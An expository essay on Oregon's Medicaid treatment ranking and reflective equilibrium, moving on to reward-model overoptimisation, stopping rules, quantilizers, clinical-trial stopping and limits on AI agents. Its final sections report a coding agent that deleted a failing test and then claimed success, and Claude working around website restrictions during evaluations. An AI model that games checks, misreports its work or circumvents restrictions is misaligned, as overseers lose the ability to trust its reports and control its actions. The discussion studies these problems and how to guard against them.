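The category weights run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care that makes little difference. The impact ratings cover healthy life, suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of those affected, and two categories have an extra rating for preventing complications. Schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, and a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2. The commission had to move fewer than 5 per cent of the lines by hand.

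The new formula clearly fits the commissioners' judgement better than the computer sort did. This doesn't show that the list is fairer or produces more health, since the same body wrote the formula and decided which results looked wrong. The commission also gave up much of its original aim. Cost now only breaks ties, so a $100,000 treatment ranks above a $100 one whenever its score is higher, however small the difference.

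Oregon's Prioritized List is about to lose its main function. Medicaid pays for 470 of its 641 lines in 2026. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators in February that federal officials will no longer let the state refuse a treatment because it ranks below the funding line. That authority ends on 1 January 2027. The list will then only guide decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary, according to the agency's *Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026). The agency's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* says that the legislature hasn't moved the line since 2012 and that Medicaid will start to cover treatment for more conditions, such as tension headaches and fibromyalgia. The state expects the extra services to raise its payments to health plans by only about 0.7 per cent.

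### Did the principle fail or the data?

Hadorn blamed the principle, arguing that cost-effectiveness leaves out the "rule of rescue", people's strong wish to save someone in danger of death even at great expense. David Eddy, another physician, put much of the blame on how Oregon had applied the principle. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to Eddy, lists his reasons: errors in the costs, imprecise descriptions of health, a misapplied method, and the omission of values such as the rule of rescue. Both men therefore agreed that the rule of rescue was missing, but Eddy thought a better analysis could include it.

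Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared each version of the list with two cost-effectiveness rankings, one based on published studies and one on Oregon's own data. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| List | Correlation with published studies | Correlation with Oregon's own data |
|---|---|---|
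| 1990 | −0.08 | +0.99 |
| 1991 | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| 1992 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | +0.24 | −0.03 |

In 1990 the computer applied the formula almost perfectly to Oregon's data, but the resulting list was unrelated to economists' published measurements of cost-effectiveness. It was therefore a poor test of ranking by cost-effectiveness. The later lists came closer to the published studies, even though the commissioners were no longer trying to rank that way. Their sense that the first list was absurd seems to have been partly a reaction to bad data.

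That can't be the full explanation. A correlation of 0.24 to 0.39 is low, so the commissioners would probably have objected to many rankings in a list based on the published studies too.

One likely error is that people rate minor problems as too severe. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, report that people in one study rated life with a small, nearly painless cyst on the hand at 92, where 0 was as bad as death and 100 was perfect health. That makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death. Oregon adapted its survey from a Californian scale with similar oddities. In the weights printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), wearing glasses or contact lenses takes 0.101 off a person's quality of life. By that weight, ten people who wear glasses for a year together lose slightly more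 than one person who is dead for that year.

Small errors of this kind have large effects because the formula multiplies them by the number of people treated. If a tooth cap improved quality of life by 0.02 instead of 0.08, its cost per healthy year would be $476, and it would rank far below surgery for appendicitis. Baron and Ubel found that people rated a treatment lower if they first considered whether it did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death.

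### Reflective equilibrium

The commissioners went back and forth between their method and their judgements until they had a list they could accept. Philosophers call the general form of this procedure reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) as a way to justify rules of logic. People test a rule by the inferences it allows and test an inference by the rules, and they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the idea to justice and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person following his method would:

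1. collect considered judgements, meaning those made calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake
2. look for principles that would explain them
3. revise a principle or a judgement wherever the two conflict
4. repeat this until nothing conflicts and no further change seems an improvement.

*Reflective equilibrium in political philosophy and its critics* (Edward, 2023) gives a rough rule for the third step. If a theory conflicts with most of someone's considered judgements, the theory has to change. If it conflicts with only a few, the person may drop those judgements instead, which people often call "biting the bullet" (*Reflective Equilibrium*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

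Suppose the committee for the treatment programme gives urgency a weight of 0.6 and benefit a weight of 0.4. A patient with urgency 0.9 and no expected benefit scores 0.54, ahead of a patient with 0.5 on both, who scores 0.50. The committee thinks it absurd to give the only place to someone the treatment can't help. It could require a minimum benefit, or drop its objection and decide that trying to help the sickest patient matters even when the attempt will fail. Either would remove the conflict, but a minimum benefit would also affect other patients, so the committee would need to check those cases before it stopped adjusting the function.

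Norman Daniels later distinguished a "wide" version, in which people also consider background theories. The committee might learn, for example, that doctors tend to underestimate how much very sick patients benefit. It would then have a reason to doubt the score of zero before changing either the weights or the judgement.

Critics object that reflective equilibrium only makes people's existing prejudices consistent. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), imagine someone who sincerely believes that people ought to kill at random now and then. That person could work out principles to match and end with a consistent set of beliefs. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved to the wide version partly to avoid this objection. Findings from psychology and history can show people that they hold a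 belief for bad reasons, but only if they let those findings count against it.

Knight replies in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgement somewhere. This is right, and it applies to Oregon's formula as much as to the commissioners, since the formula relied on people's ratings of illness. But some judgements may deserve more trust than others. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article describes an alternative in which intuitions are fallible but count as evidence in their own right, not just because they fit with other beliefs.

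One way to test the charge of prejudice is to check whether any judgement has ever given way. The commission did let new evidence change rankings. For example, it moved cochlear implants up after learning that they worked better than it had thought. But in the largest conflicts, in 1990 and 1993, the formula or its output changed and the commissioners' judgements largely stayed the same. That may have been correct, but a body that always favours its own intuitions over its formula will learn little from the formula.

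### The case for letting the function win

Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), argues that many intuitions are products of evolution and that a moral theory need not follow them. He discusses two cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. Most people would pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but most would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks people evolved a strong reaction only against pushing because our ancestors could kill that way but not by throwing a switch. He sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing existed a million years ago.

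The psychologist Joshua Greene supports this with experiments. In one, published with colleagues in 2009, 31 per cent of participants approved of pushing the man, but 63 per cent of another group approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. The man dies and the five survive in both versions. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic reactions work well in familiar situations, but people have had no chance to develop good ones for unfamiliar problems. Deciding how to spend a state's medical budget is such a problem, so on Greene's view people should rely more on explicit calculation there.

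In *Circular Altruism* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines 500 people in danger. One option saves 400 for certain, and the other has a 90 per cent chance of saving all 500 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. He expects most people to prefer the certain rescue, although the gamble saves 450 on average. But the gamble sounds better when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found a similar reversal in 1981. With 600 lives at stake, 72 per cent of participants chose to save 200 for certain, but only 22 per cent chose the same option when it was described as 400 people dying.

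People's feelings also respond weakly to scale. In a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A reward function that multiplies the value of saving one bird by the number of birds saved does not have this weakness.

Baron and Ubel tested whether a similar error could explain the wish to rearrange a list like Oregon's. In their first experiment, 70 people rated how much good 16 treatments did, taking the costs into account. They then saw the treatments ranked by their own ratings, with the costs shown, and could mark any that seemed too high or too low. The 47 who made changes tended to move expensive treatments up, but the average correlation between cost and upward moves was only 0.11. In a later experiment, participants rated benefits alone, and the computer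 divided their ratings by cost. The correlation rose to about 0.4, and stayed there when each line shown to another group began with the number of people the same money would treat.

Baron and Ubel think people choosing between options focus on the most prominent attribute, which in medicine is the benefit to each patient. They recommend repeating the procedure that produced a ranking, perhaps with extra checks, instead of moving items by intuition.

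In the later experiment, participants had never agreed that the computer should divide by cost, so those who moved costly treatments up may have been rejecting that principle. The first experiment avoids this problem, but the original ratings also reflected cost only weakly. Multiplying a treatment's cost by ten lowered its rating by only about 2.5 points out of 100. The participants were also online volunteers revising an imaginary list. Still, the advice to repeat the procedure is a good default, because changing the method affects all similar treatments, while moving a treatment by hand affects only the one somebody noticed.

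Selim Berker objects to Singer's and Greene's arguments in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). Experiments can show that physical force affects people's judgements, but the claim that it shouldn't is itself a moral judgement, which critics of intuition have to make by reflection, like everyone else. Evolution presumably also gave people the belief that pain is bad, and a reward function that scores suffering depends on that belief.

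The argument therefore works best when people reject the influence themselves once they see it. Few would defend caring more about an outcome because of how someone described it. But people prefer treating appendicitis before capping a tooth because the patient with appendicitis may die, which most people think should count. An evolutionary explanation of why people care about death doesn't show that they are wrong to care about it.

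Also, the evidence on wording and numbers shows that some of people's answers are wrong, but not that adding up lives or healthy years is the correct alternative. Someone might prefer saving 400 people for certain to a gamble that would save more on average, because they want to avoid any chance of saving nobody. If they keep that preference however the choice is worded, they aren't confused.

Yudkowsky defends adding up harms across people, even when each harm is tiny. He would rather have one person tortured for 50 years than have an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. One argument for this is that a slightly milder torture for vastly more people seems worse than the original, and repeating that step enough times leads to the specks. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step or hold circular preferences. Some philosophers reject a step,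 saying that no number of trivial harms can equal a grave one.

Oregon's 17 ranked categories amounted to strict priorities of this kind. The commission later concluded that some treatments in a lower category matter more than some in a higher one, so its next formula used category weights that allowed them to rank above those treatments. This experience suggests that strict priorities are hard to maintain across hundreds of treatments, but it doesn't show that people should accept every trade-off that follows from adding up.

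### The case for letting the intuition win

The simplest argument for trusting an intuition is that people can be surer of it than of any principle that contradicts it. Nearly everyone is more confident that appendicitis surgery should come before capping a tooth than that a state should rank treatments by cost per year of healthy life. If people have to reject one of these beliefs, it makes sense to keep the one more likely to be right.

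However, a principle can produce a ranking only when combined with data, so a wrong result in Oregon's list shows only that at least one of the two was wrong. Suppose the commissioners had begun 90 per cent sure of the principle and 70 per cent sure of the data, and that the two were independent. The chance that both were right was then 63 per cent. Once the list made the commissioners certain that at least one was wrong, their confidence in the principle should have fallen to 0.27 / 0.37, or about 73 per cent, and their confidence in the data to 0.07 / 0.37, or about 19 per cent. Confidence falls further in whichever was less certain at the start. By dropping the formula at once, the commissioners treated the result as stronger evidence against the principle than it was.

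An intuition may also respond to something the function leaves out. The commission's formula included severity, through the gain in quality of life, but gave no extra credit for helping the people who were worst off. Raising one person's quality of life from 0.1 to 0.2 counted the same as raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9, and many people think the first matters more. So DiPrete and Coffman aren't quite right when they say the commission learned that the formula could measure the cost of treating a condition but not how important it was to treat it.

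Researchers can try to measure such a preference and include it in their analysis. Baron and Ubel give the example of a person who places a condition halfway between death and normal health, but would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. The first answer implies that a cure is worth half a life, and the second implies at most a quarter. Some researchers use the second kind of question, known as a person trade-off, because it has people decide directly how to divide help between others. An analysis based on these answers could include part of what Hadorn thought cost-effectiveness had to omit.

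The rule of rescue combines the desire to help those closest to death with a less defensible desire to help those whose names and faces people know. Coby Howard's case involved both. Kitzhaber replied that people who lacked basic care could also become seriously ill or die, though no newspaper would report on them individually. A reward function that ignored names would treat identified and unidentified patients alike, and here it seems better than the intuition. The intuition has a much stronger claim to change the function when it favors patients who are closer to death.

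Michael Huemer takes a middle position in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008). He thinks moral knowledge has to start from intuitions, but many of them are biased. Emotion and evolved reactions can distort judgements about particular cases, and mid-level principles, such as rules about sex or property, often reflect a person's culture. Huemer puts more trust in abstract, formal intuitions, such as the idea that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. He expects relying on these to lead people to revise many common moral beliefs.

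Formal intuitions provide some useful checks on a reward function. Two patients who are alike in every relevant way should get the same score, and a ranking should not be circular. But any fixed set of weights in a linear score passes both tests, so formal intuitions can't be used to decide whether urgency should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. Someone has to judge particular trade-offs, and Huemer's argument is a reason to examine those judgements carefully, but it can't replace them.

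### How much should an objection count?

Treating both the function and the intuition as fallible evidence makes it possible to calculate how far an objection should change people's minds. Suppose a function has an 80 per cent chance of being right about which of two patients to treat first, and a judge is right about such cases 80 per cent of the time. (Anyone who doubts that moral questions have right answers can take "right" to mean what people would conclude with full information and enough thought.)

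The odds that the function is right start at 4 to 1. The judge will disagree with it 20 per cent of the time if it is right and 80 per cent if it is wrong, so each independent disagreement divides the odds by four. One disagreement brings them to 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. Five bring them to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4 per cent.

Each agreement cancels one dissent. If three judges dissent and two agree with the function, the result is 50 per cent, the same as after a single dissent. A commission that records only complaints will make its function look much worse than it is.

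The result depends heavily on whether the five judges err independently. If a shared bias makes them always right or wrong together, the second to fifth dissents add nothing, and the probability that the function is right stays at 50 per cent. Usually nobody knows whether judges share a bias, so the table gives that probability after five dissents for different chances that all five repeat one judgement.

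| Chance that all five share one judgement | Probability that the function is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a 10 per cent chance that the judges share a bias makes the function about 45 times as likely to be right as it would be if they were certainly independent. Adding many more judges of the same kind would not help, because with the same 10 per cent chance, a thousand unanimous dissents would bring the function's probability of being right back to about 50 per cent. A thousand independent judges who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would almost never all agree, so unanimity would be a sign that the judges were repeating one judgement.

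If Singer's evolutionary explanation is correct, agreement among millions of people may be little better evidence than one person's opinion. But one opinion still lowers confidence in the function from 80 to 50 per cent. To show that the opinion is no evidence at all, a critic has to show that people would be just as likely to object if the function were right. Suppose 80 per cent of people would want to move an expensive treatment up when it ranked too low, and 70 per cent would want to do so even when its rank was correct. An objection would then lower confidence only from 80 to about 78 per cent. Baron and Ubel's experiments would support a conclusion of this kind if they showed that people neglect cost, but they show this only in part.

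Oregon shows how hard independence is to establish. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) reports that 85 per cent of items kept almost the same rank when the commission changed to an entirely different method after the federal rejection. This similarity may mainly reflect the commission's own opinions rather than two methods confirming each other, because the commission had moved about three quarters of the lines by hand after the second computer sort. The public forums were not very independent of the medical profession either, since two thirds of those attending were health care providers and only 5 per cent were on Medicaid.

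The commissioners' unanimous rejection of the first list is better evidence, because they included a social worker and representatives of patients as well as doctors. It would have been better still if they had written down their objections privately before discussing them. Asking people with different training and stakes also helps. So does rewording the question and asking it again on another day, since people often change their answers to close cases.

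### Finding the fault

Even strong evidence that a result is wrong may not show what to change. The forecast may be wrong, the reward function may lack an attribute or have a wrong weight, or the intuition may be mistaken after all. In an urgent case, people may need to override the result before they know the cause.

*Are the predicted outcomes correct?* This question is the best one to start with because records can often answer it without any argument about values. In Oregon, officials could have checked whether a tooth cap cost $38 and lasted four years. A forecast can also be wrong even when the result looks fine, as when a faulty simulation predicted more lung transplants for patients with blood type O. The remedy is to correct the forecast and run the same reward function again.

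If people would still object when the cases were equal on everything the function measures, they are responding to something outside it. To test this, an analyst could describe two treatments with the same cost, gain in quality of life and duration, one for patients close to death and the other for patients in fairly good health. A firm preference for the first would mean that people care how badly off patients are to begin with. They would then have to decide whether that should count, because people can also respond to a patient's name or appearance, which nobody should add to the function.

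*At what rate would people make the trade?* If the objection disappears when the cases are equal, a weight may be wrong. Oregon's figures imply that capping teeth for about 146 people does as much good as one operation for appendicitis. If people say it would take 10,000, the gain from a cap would have to be about 0.001 instead of 0.08. If they say no number would be enough, changing the weight won't help, and the function needs a strict priority or a threshold. A new weight also affects every other case that involves the same attribute, so people should check those results before adopting it.

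An analyst can test whether people still object after changes that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the options, describing deaths instead of lives saved, or removing names. The analyst can also show who would lose if the objection succeeded. If people then stop objecting, the reward function should stay as it was. In Coby Howard's case, the analyst would have asked whether people would still pay for the transplant if they didn't know his name but did know the names of the patients who would go without basic care.

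## When should an automated process stop, and who should decide?

Testing a reward function against people's objections removes some of its errors, but rarely all. With enough optimization, a system may raise its score by exploiting the errors that remain, so people also have to decide when it should stop.

There are three reasons to stop an automated process: it has reached its goal, the likely benefit of the next step doesn't justify the resources it would use, or continuing has become harmful. People can often check directly whether the process has reached its goal, and designers may build that check into the task as a terminal condition. Deciding whether another step is worthwhile requires a forecast. Harm can be the hardest to notice because the score may keep rising as the harm grows.

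Designers can calculate when a process should stop if they know the penalty for each further try. Suppose a computer is searching for a good delivery route. Each new route is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1, and the final score is the quality of the best route minus 0.02 for each try. If the best route so far has quality x, the next one is better with probability 1 − x, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from another try is therefore (1 − x)²/2. This equals 0.02 when x = 0.8, so the computer should stop once it finds a route of at least that quality. The stopping point depends on how much each try counts against the quality of the route, and somebody has to choose that weight.

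### When the score rises and the result gets worse

The calculation assumes that the computer measures quality correctly. If it measures only a proxy, more searching can lower the true quality. This is a form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Engineers often train these models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they called the "gold" score.

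One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a program writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other is reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the program from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of its answers before and after. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

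best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast true quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 147 answers. The formula, found using values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

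Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate true quality, as with the simulated kidney policies. But if the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point on the proxy still brings half a point of true quality on average. Gao and colleagues mainly blame behaviour unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy will reward length, and the program may write answers so long that further length no longer helps.

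In their experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour worked like stopping early. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given distance from that behaviour. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The experiments also leave out any gap between the large model's verdicts and what people want, and the programs were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

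Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n and some similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. This makes the best stopping point easy to search for, but their search method needs true scores. Quality can also fall before it rises, so an engineer who stopped at the first decline would sometimes be wrong.

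### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a stopping rule that doesn't need true scores. The rule is like one for a walker who wants to get as far north as possible in a walled field, using a compass that may be wrong by up to 30 degrees. Following the compass across open ground always takes the walker north. At a wall, the walker follows it in the direction closest to the compass heading. If that direction is less than 60 degrees from the heading, the total error is below 90 degrees and the walker is still moving north. Beyond 60 degrees, the walker may be heading south and should stop.

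In reinforcement learning, the compass is the proxy, north is the true reward, and the walls are the limits on what a program can do. If θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, training should stop when

gain in proxy reward / change in behaviour < sin(θ) × steepest possible rate of gain

The change in behaviour is the change in how often the program takes each action in each situation. With θ at 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its steepest rate. With θ at 10 degrees, it can continue until the rate falls to about 17 per cent of the steepest.

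The researchers tested the rule in thousands of small simulated worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. That is a large loss when most runs would have had no fall to prevent, so the rule suits tasks where a fall would do serious harm.

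The guarantee also depends on θ. If the proxy is further from the true reward than the designer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. People then have to judge how wrong their reward function might be instead of when to stop, which is not obviously easier.

### Budgets and outside checks

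If a proxy comes from people's comparisons, more comparisons should make it safe to optimise further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much further. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n sampling with large n, K is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among about ten times as many answers. The gain grows very slowly, with √log M, which rises by only about 40 per cent over the range the researchers tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

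The formula fitted their experimental results well, even when they added noise that reversed a third of the comparisons. But a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments again used a large reward model in place of people.

Another approach is to decide when to stop using a measure other than the proxy. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes that computing platforms end a training run once its score on a separate test has peaked. In the paper's illustration, that score peaks about 55 per cent of the way through training, while the reward model's score keeps improving. A platform that relied on the reward model's score would give the run more computing power just as its test results began to get worse.

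Stopping early helps only if optimisation first improves the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example with five possible outputs and a true reward of 0.31 before optimisation. When the proxy overrates rare outputs, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. But if it overrates the most common output, even a tightly limited form of optimisation can reduce the true reward to 0.04, so the designer has to repair the reward function.

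Researchers disagree about how useful such limits will be for very capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, almost any objective that judges an agent by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents this and still produces valuable outcomes. In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The two positions are compatible, since a proof that the right limit exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, or that companies would accept the lost performance. The rewards lost in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments give some support to DeepMind's doubts.

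### Satisficing and quantilizers

Designers can also limit optimisation before a search begins. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough, as the delivery search does when it stops at 0.8. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), he wanted a model of rational choice that fitted the information and computing power that people and animals actually have. Satisficing can save a lot of computation, and *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) adds that accepting less than the optimum leaves room for other goals. For example, a robot with enough battery for its task can use more power than the minimum to take a slightly longer route that is better in other ways.

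However, a harmful option can also be good enough. A program told to earn at least a million dollars on the stock market might do so by causing a crash. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the "quantilizer" for objectives that leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses the stock market as its example. A quantilizer starts from a set of actions that people trust as a whole, such as what human traders normally do. It ranks them by the imperfect objective and picks at random from the top fraction q.

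Suppose a trusted set of 1,000 trading plans includes one that would crash the market, and that plan also has the highest predicted profit. A program that maximises predicted profit will choose it. A quantilizer with q = 10 per cent picks one of the top 100 plans at random, so it has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the harmful plan. With q = 1 per cent, it picks from the top 10, and the chance rises to 10 per cent. In general, compared with picking from the whole set at random, a quantilizer makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as high. A smaller q brings higher profits on average but weaker protection.

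*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains a rotten one, and asks where trusted sets come from. If 5 per cent of ordinary trading plans were harmful and all of them scored well, they would make up half of the top tenth. A quantilizer therefore protects against rare disasters much better than against common bad habits. It also offers little help with new problems that nobody has a trusted way of handling.

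### How doctors decide to stop a trial

Medicine has the most developed practice of deciding when to stop. Researchers running a clinical trial often look at the results before it ends. Continuing the trial can keep an effective treatment from the control group, but stopping because of early results that are a fluke could lead doctors to adopt a useless treatment.

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of concluding that a treatment with no effect helps or harms. If they test at that level each time they look at the data from a trial, the overall risk of a false positive grows. *The standards of reporting trials in pets (PetSORT)*, a guideline for veterinary trials, gives a figure of 23 per cent, which is the risk for five independent tests. But each look at a trial includes the data from earlier looks, so the risk with five evenly spaced looks is about 14 per cent.

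In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a correction that requires very strong evidence at first and less towards the end, which keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent. With five looks, the result at look k must be at least 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors from no effect. The table's last column compares the smallest effect that would pass with the effect the trial was designed to detect, assuming a 90 per cent chance of detecting it.

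| Look | Risk of a false positive so far, testing at 5% each time | O'Brien-Fleming p-value needed | Smallest effect that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.000005 | 3.1 times the expected effect |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0013 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 11% | 0.008 | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 13% | 0.023 | 0.8 times |
| 5 | 14% | 0.041 | 0.6 times |

When a trial crosses a stopping boundary, an independent data monitoring committee normally reviews the results and recommends whether to continue, so the trial doesn't end automatically. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* lists what the committee has to consider, including future patients, the risk of publishing an exaggerated benefit, and side effects that may appear late. A committee might therefore recommend continuing past a boundary to learn whether a drug that prevents heart attacks also causes cancer. It might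 also recommend stopping before the boundary if patients are being harmed, since few people would want proof of harm to be as strong as proof of benefit.

In 2003, Keith Wheatley and David Clayton described a case in which judgement worked well. Early results from a British leukaemia trial suggested that an extra course of chemotherapy cut the risk of death by about half. The committee thought the effect was too large to be plausible and let the trial continue, and by the end the benefit had disappeared.

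### Do early stops exaggerate benefits?

A trial that stops early for benefit is likely to have stopped at what the study protocol *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* calls a "random high". This is because, as the table shows, a trial of a treatment that works exactly as well as expected can stop at the second look only if it overestimates the effect by more than half.

That study, published by Dirk Bassler and colleagues in 2010, compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that did not stop early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if a treatment cut deaths by 20 per cent in the completed trials, it would appear to cut them by about 43 per cent in the stopped ones. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and it did not depend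 on whether the trial had a formal stopping rule.

Several statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, objected that comparing stopped trials with completed ones was itself biased. Early stopping removes the luckiest trials from the completed group, so the completed trials tend to underestimate the benefit. Suppose a drug truly cuts deaths by 20 per cent. Of ten trials, two stop early and show a cut of 40 per cent, while the other eight finish and show an average cut of 15 per cent. The average over all ten is the true 20 per cent. The stopped trials overstate the true effect by a factor of 2, but comparing them with the completed trials gives a factor of 2.7.

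The objection is a sound reason to question the size of the exaggeration in stopped trials, but it doesn't show that there is none. Simulations can avoid the problem because the researcher sets the true effect. Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials this way in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, though the results then depend on assumptions about how many drugs work well. Both sides' arguments favour waiting for a reasonable amount of data and treating the estimate from a very early stop as too high.

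*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns especially against unplanned looks at the data after very few events. It asks researchers to report why a trial stopped, who decided, and what part the funder played. It would be useful for AI developers to report the same things. An engineer who tests 20 versions of a model saved during training and keeps the best is also likely to stop at a version that scored high by chance. Testing the chosen version again would give a fairer score.

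### Limits for AI agents

An AI agent, such as a program that writes and runs code, may take hundreds of actions on one task. The simplest way to stop it is a limit on steps or spending. Suppose half of the tasks are impossible and the agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of the others per attempt. Each attempt costs $1 and a solution is worth $10. The first attempt brings 0.5 × 0.3 × $10 = $1.50 on average. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible, so the second attempt brings about $1.24 and the third $0.99. The limit should be two attempts, because the third brings less than it costs. If a solution were worth $20, the limit should be five.

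Such a limit controls waste, but an agent can still do a lot of harm for $2, and the limit may stop it one step short of success. Developers therefore also let agents run until they meet a stated condition. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes this arrangement in the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. The condition is a proxy for the finished job, so an agent told to continue until all tests pass can meet it by deleting a test.

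*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, describes an agent that deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions. This is rare enough for an agent's report to be useful, but someone who runs 50 sessions a week should expect about one seriously false report in that time. A separate program or a person should therefore check whether the goal has been met.

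People can also approve each action or interrupt the agent while it works. The AI company Anthropic studied both in its coding agent, Claude Code, and reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9 per cent.

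Anthropic thinks experienced users switch from approving actions in advance to actively monitoring them. That fits the figures, but they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The commonest reasons for either kind of stop have little to do with danger:

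| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostics | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
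| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

People who interrupted the agent because they had enough help had reached their goal, and many of those who found it slow or excessive stopped because continuing wasn't worth the time or resources. Harm was not a common reason, perhaps because it was rare or because people didn't notice it. The data come from one company's product between late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the reasons.

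An agent that asks about unclear instructions may still fail to stop at a barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. In most of them, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removed the opportunity for such actions instead of relying on the model to recognise when to stop.

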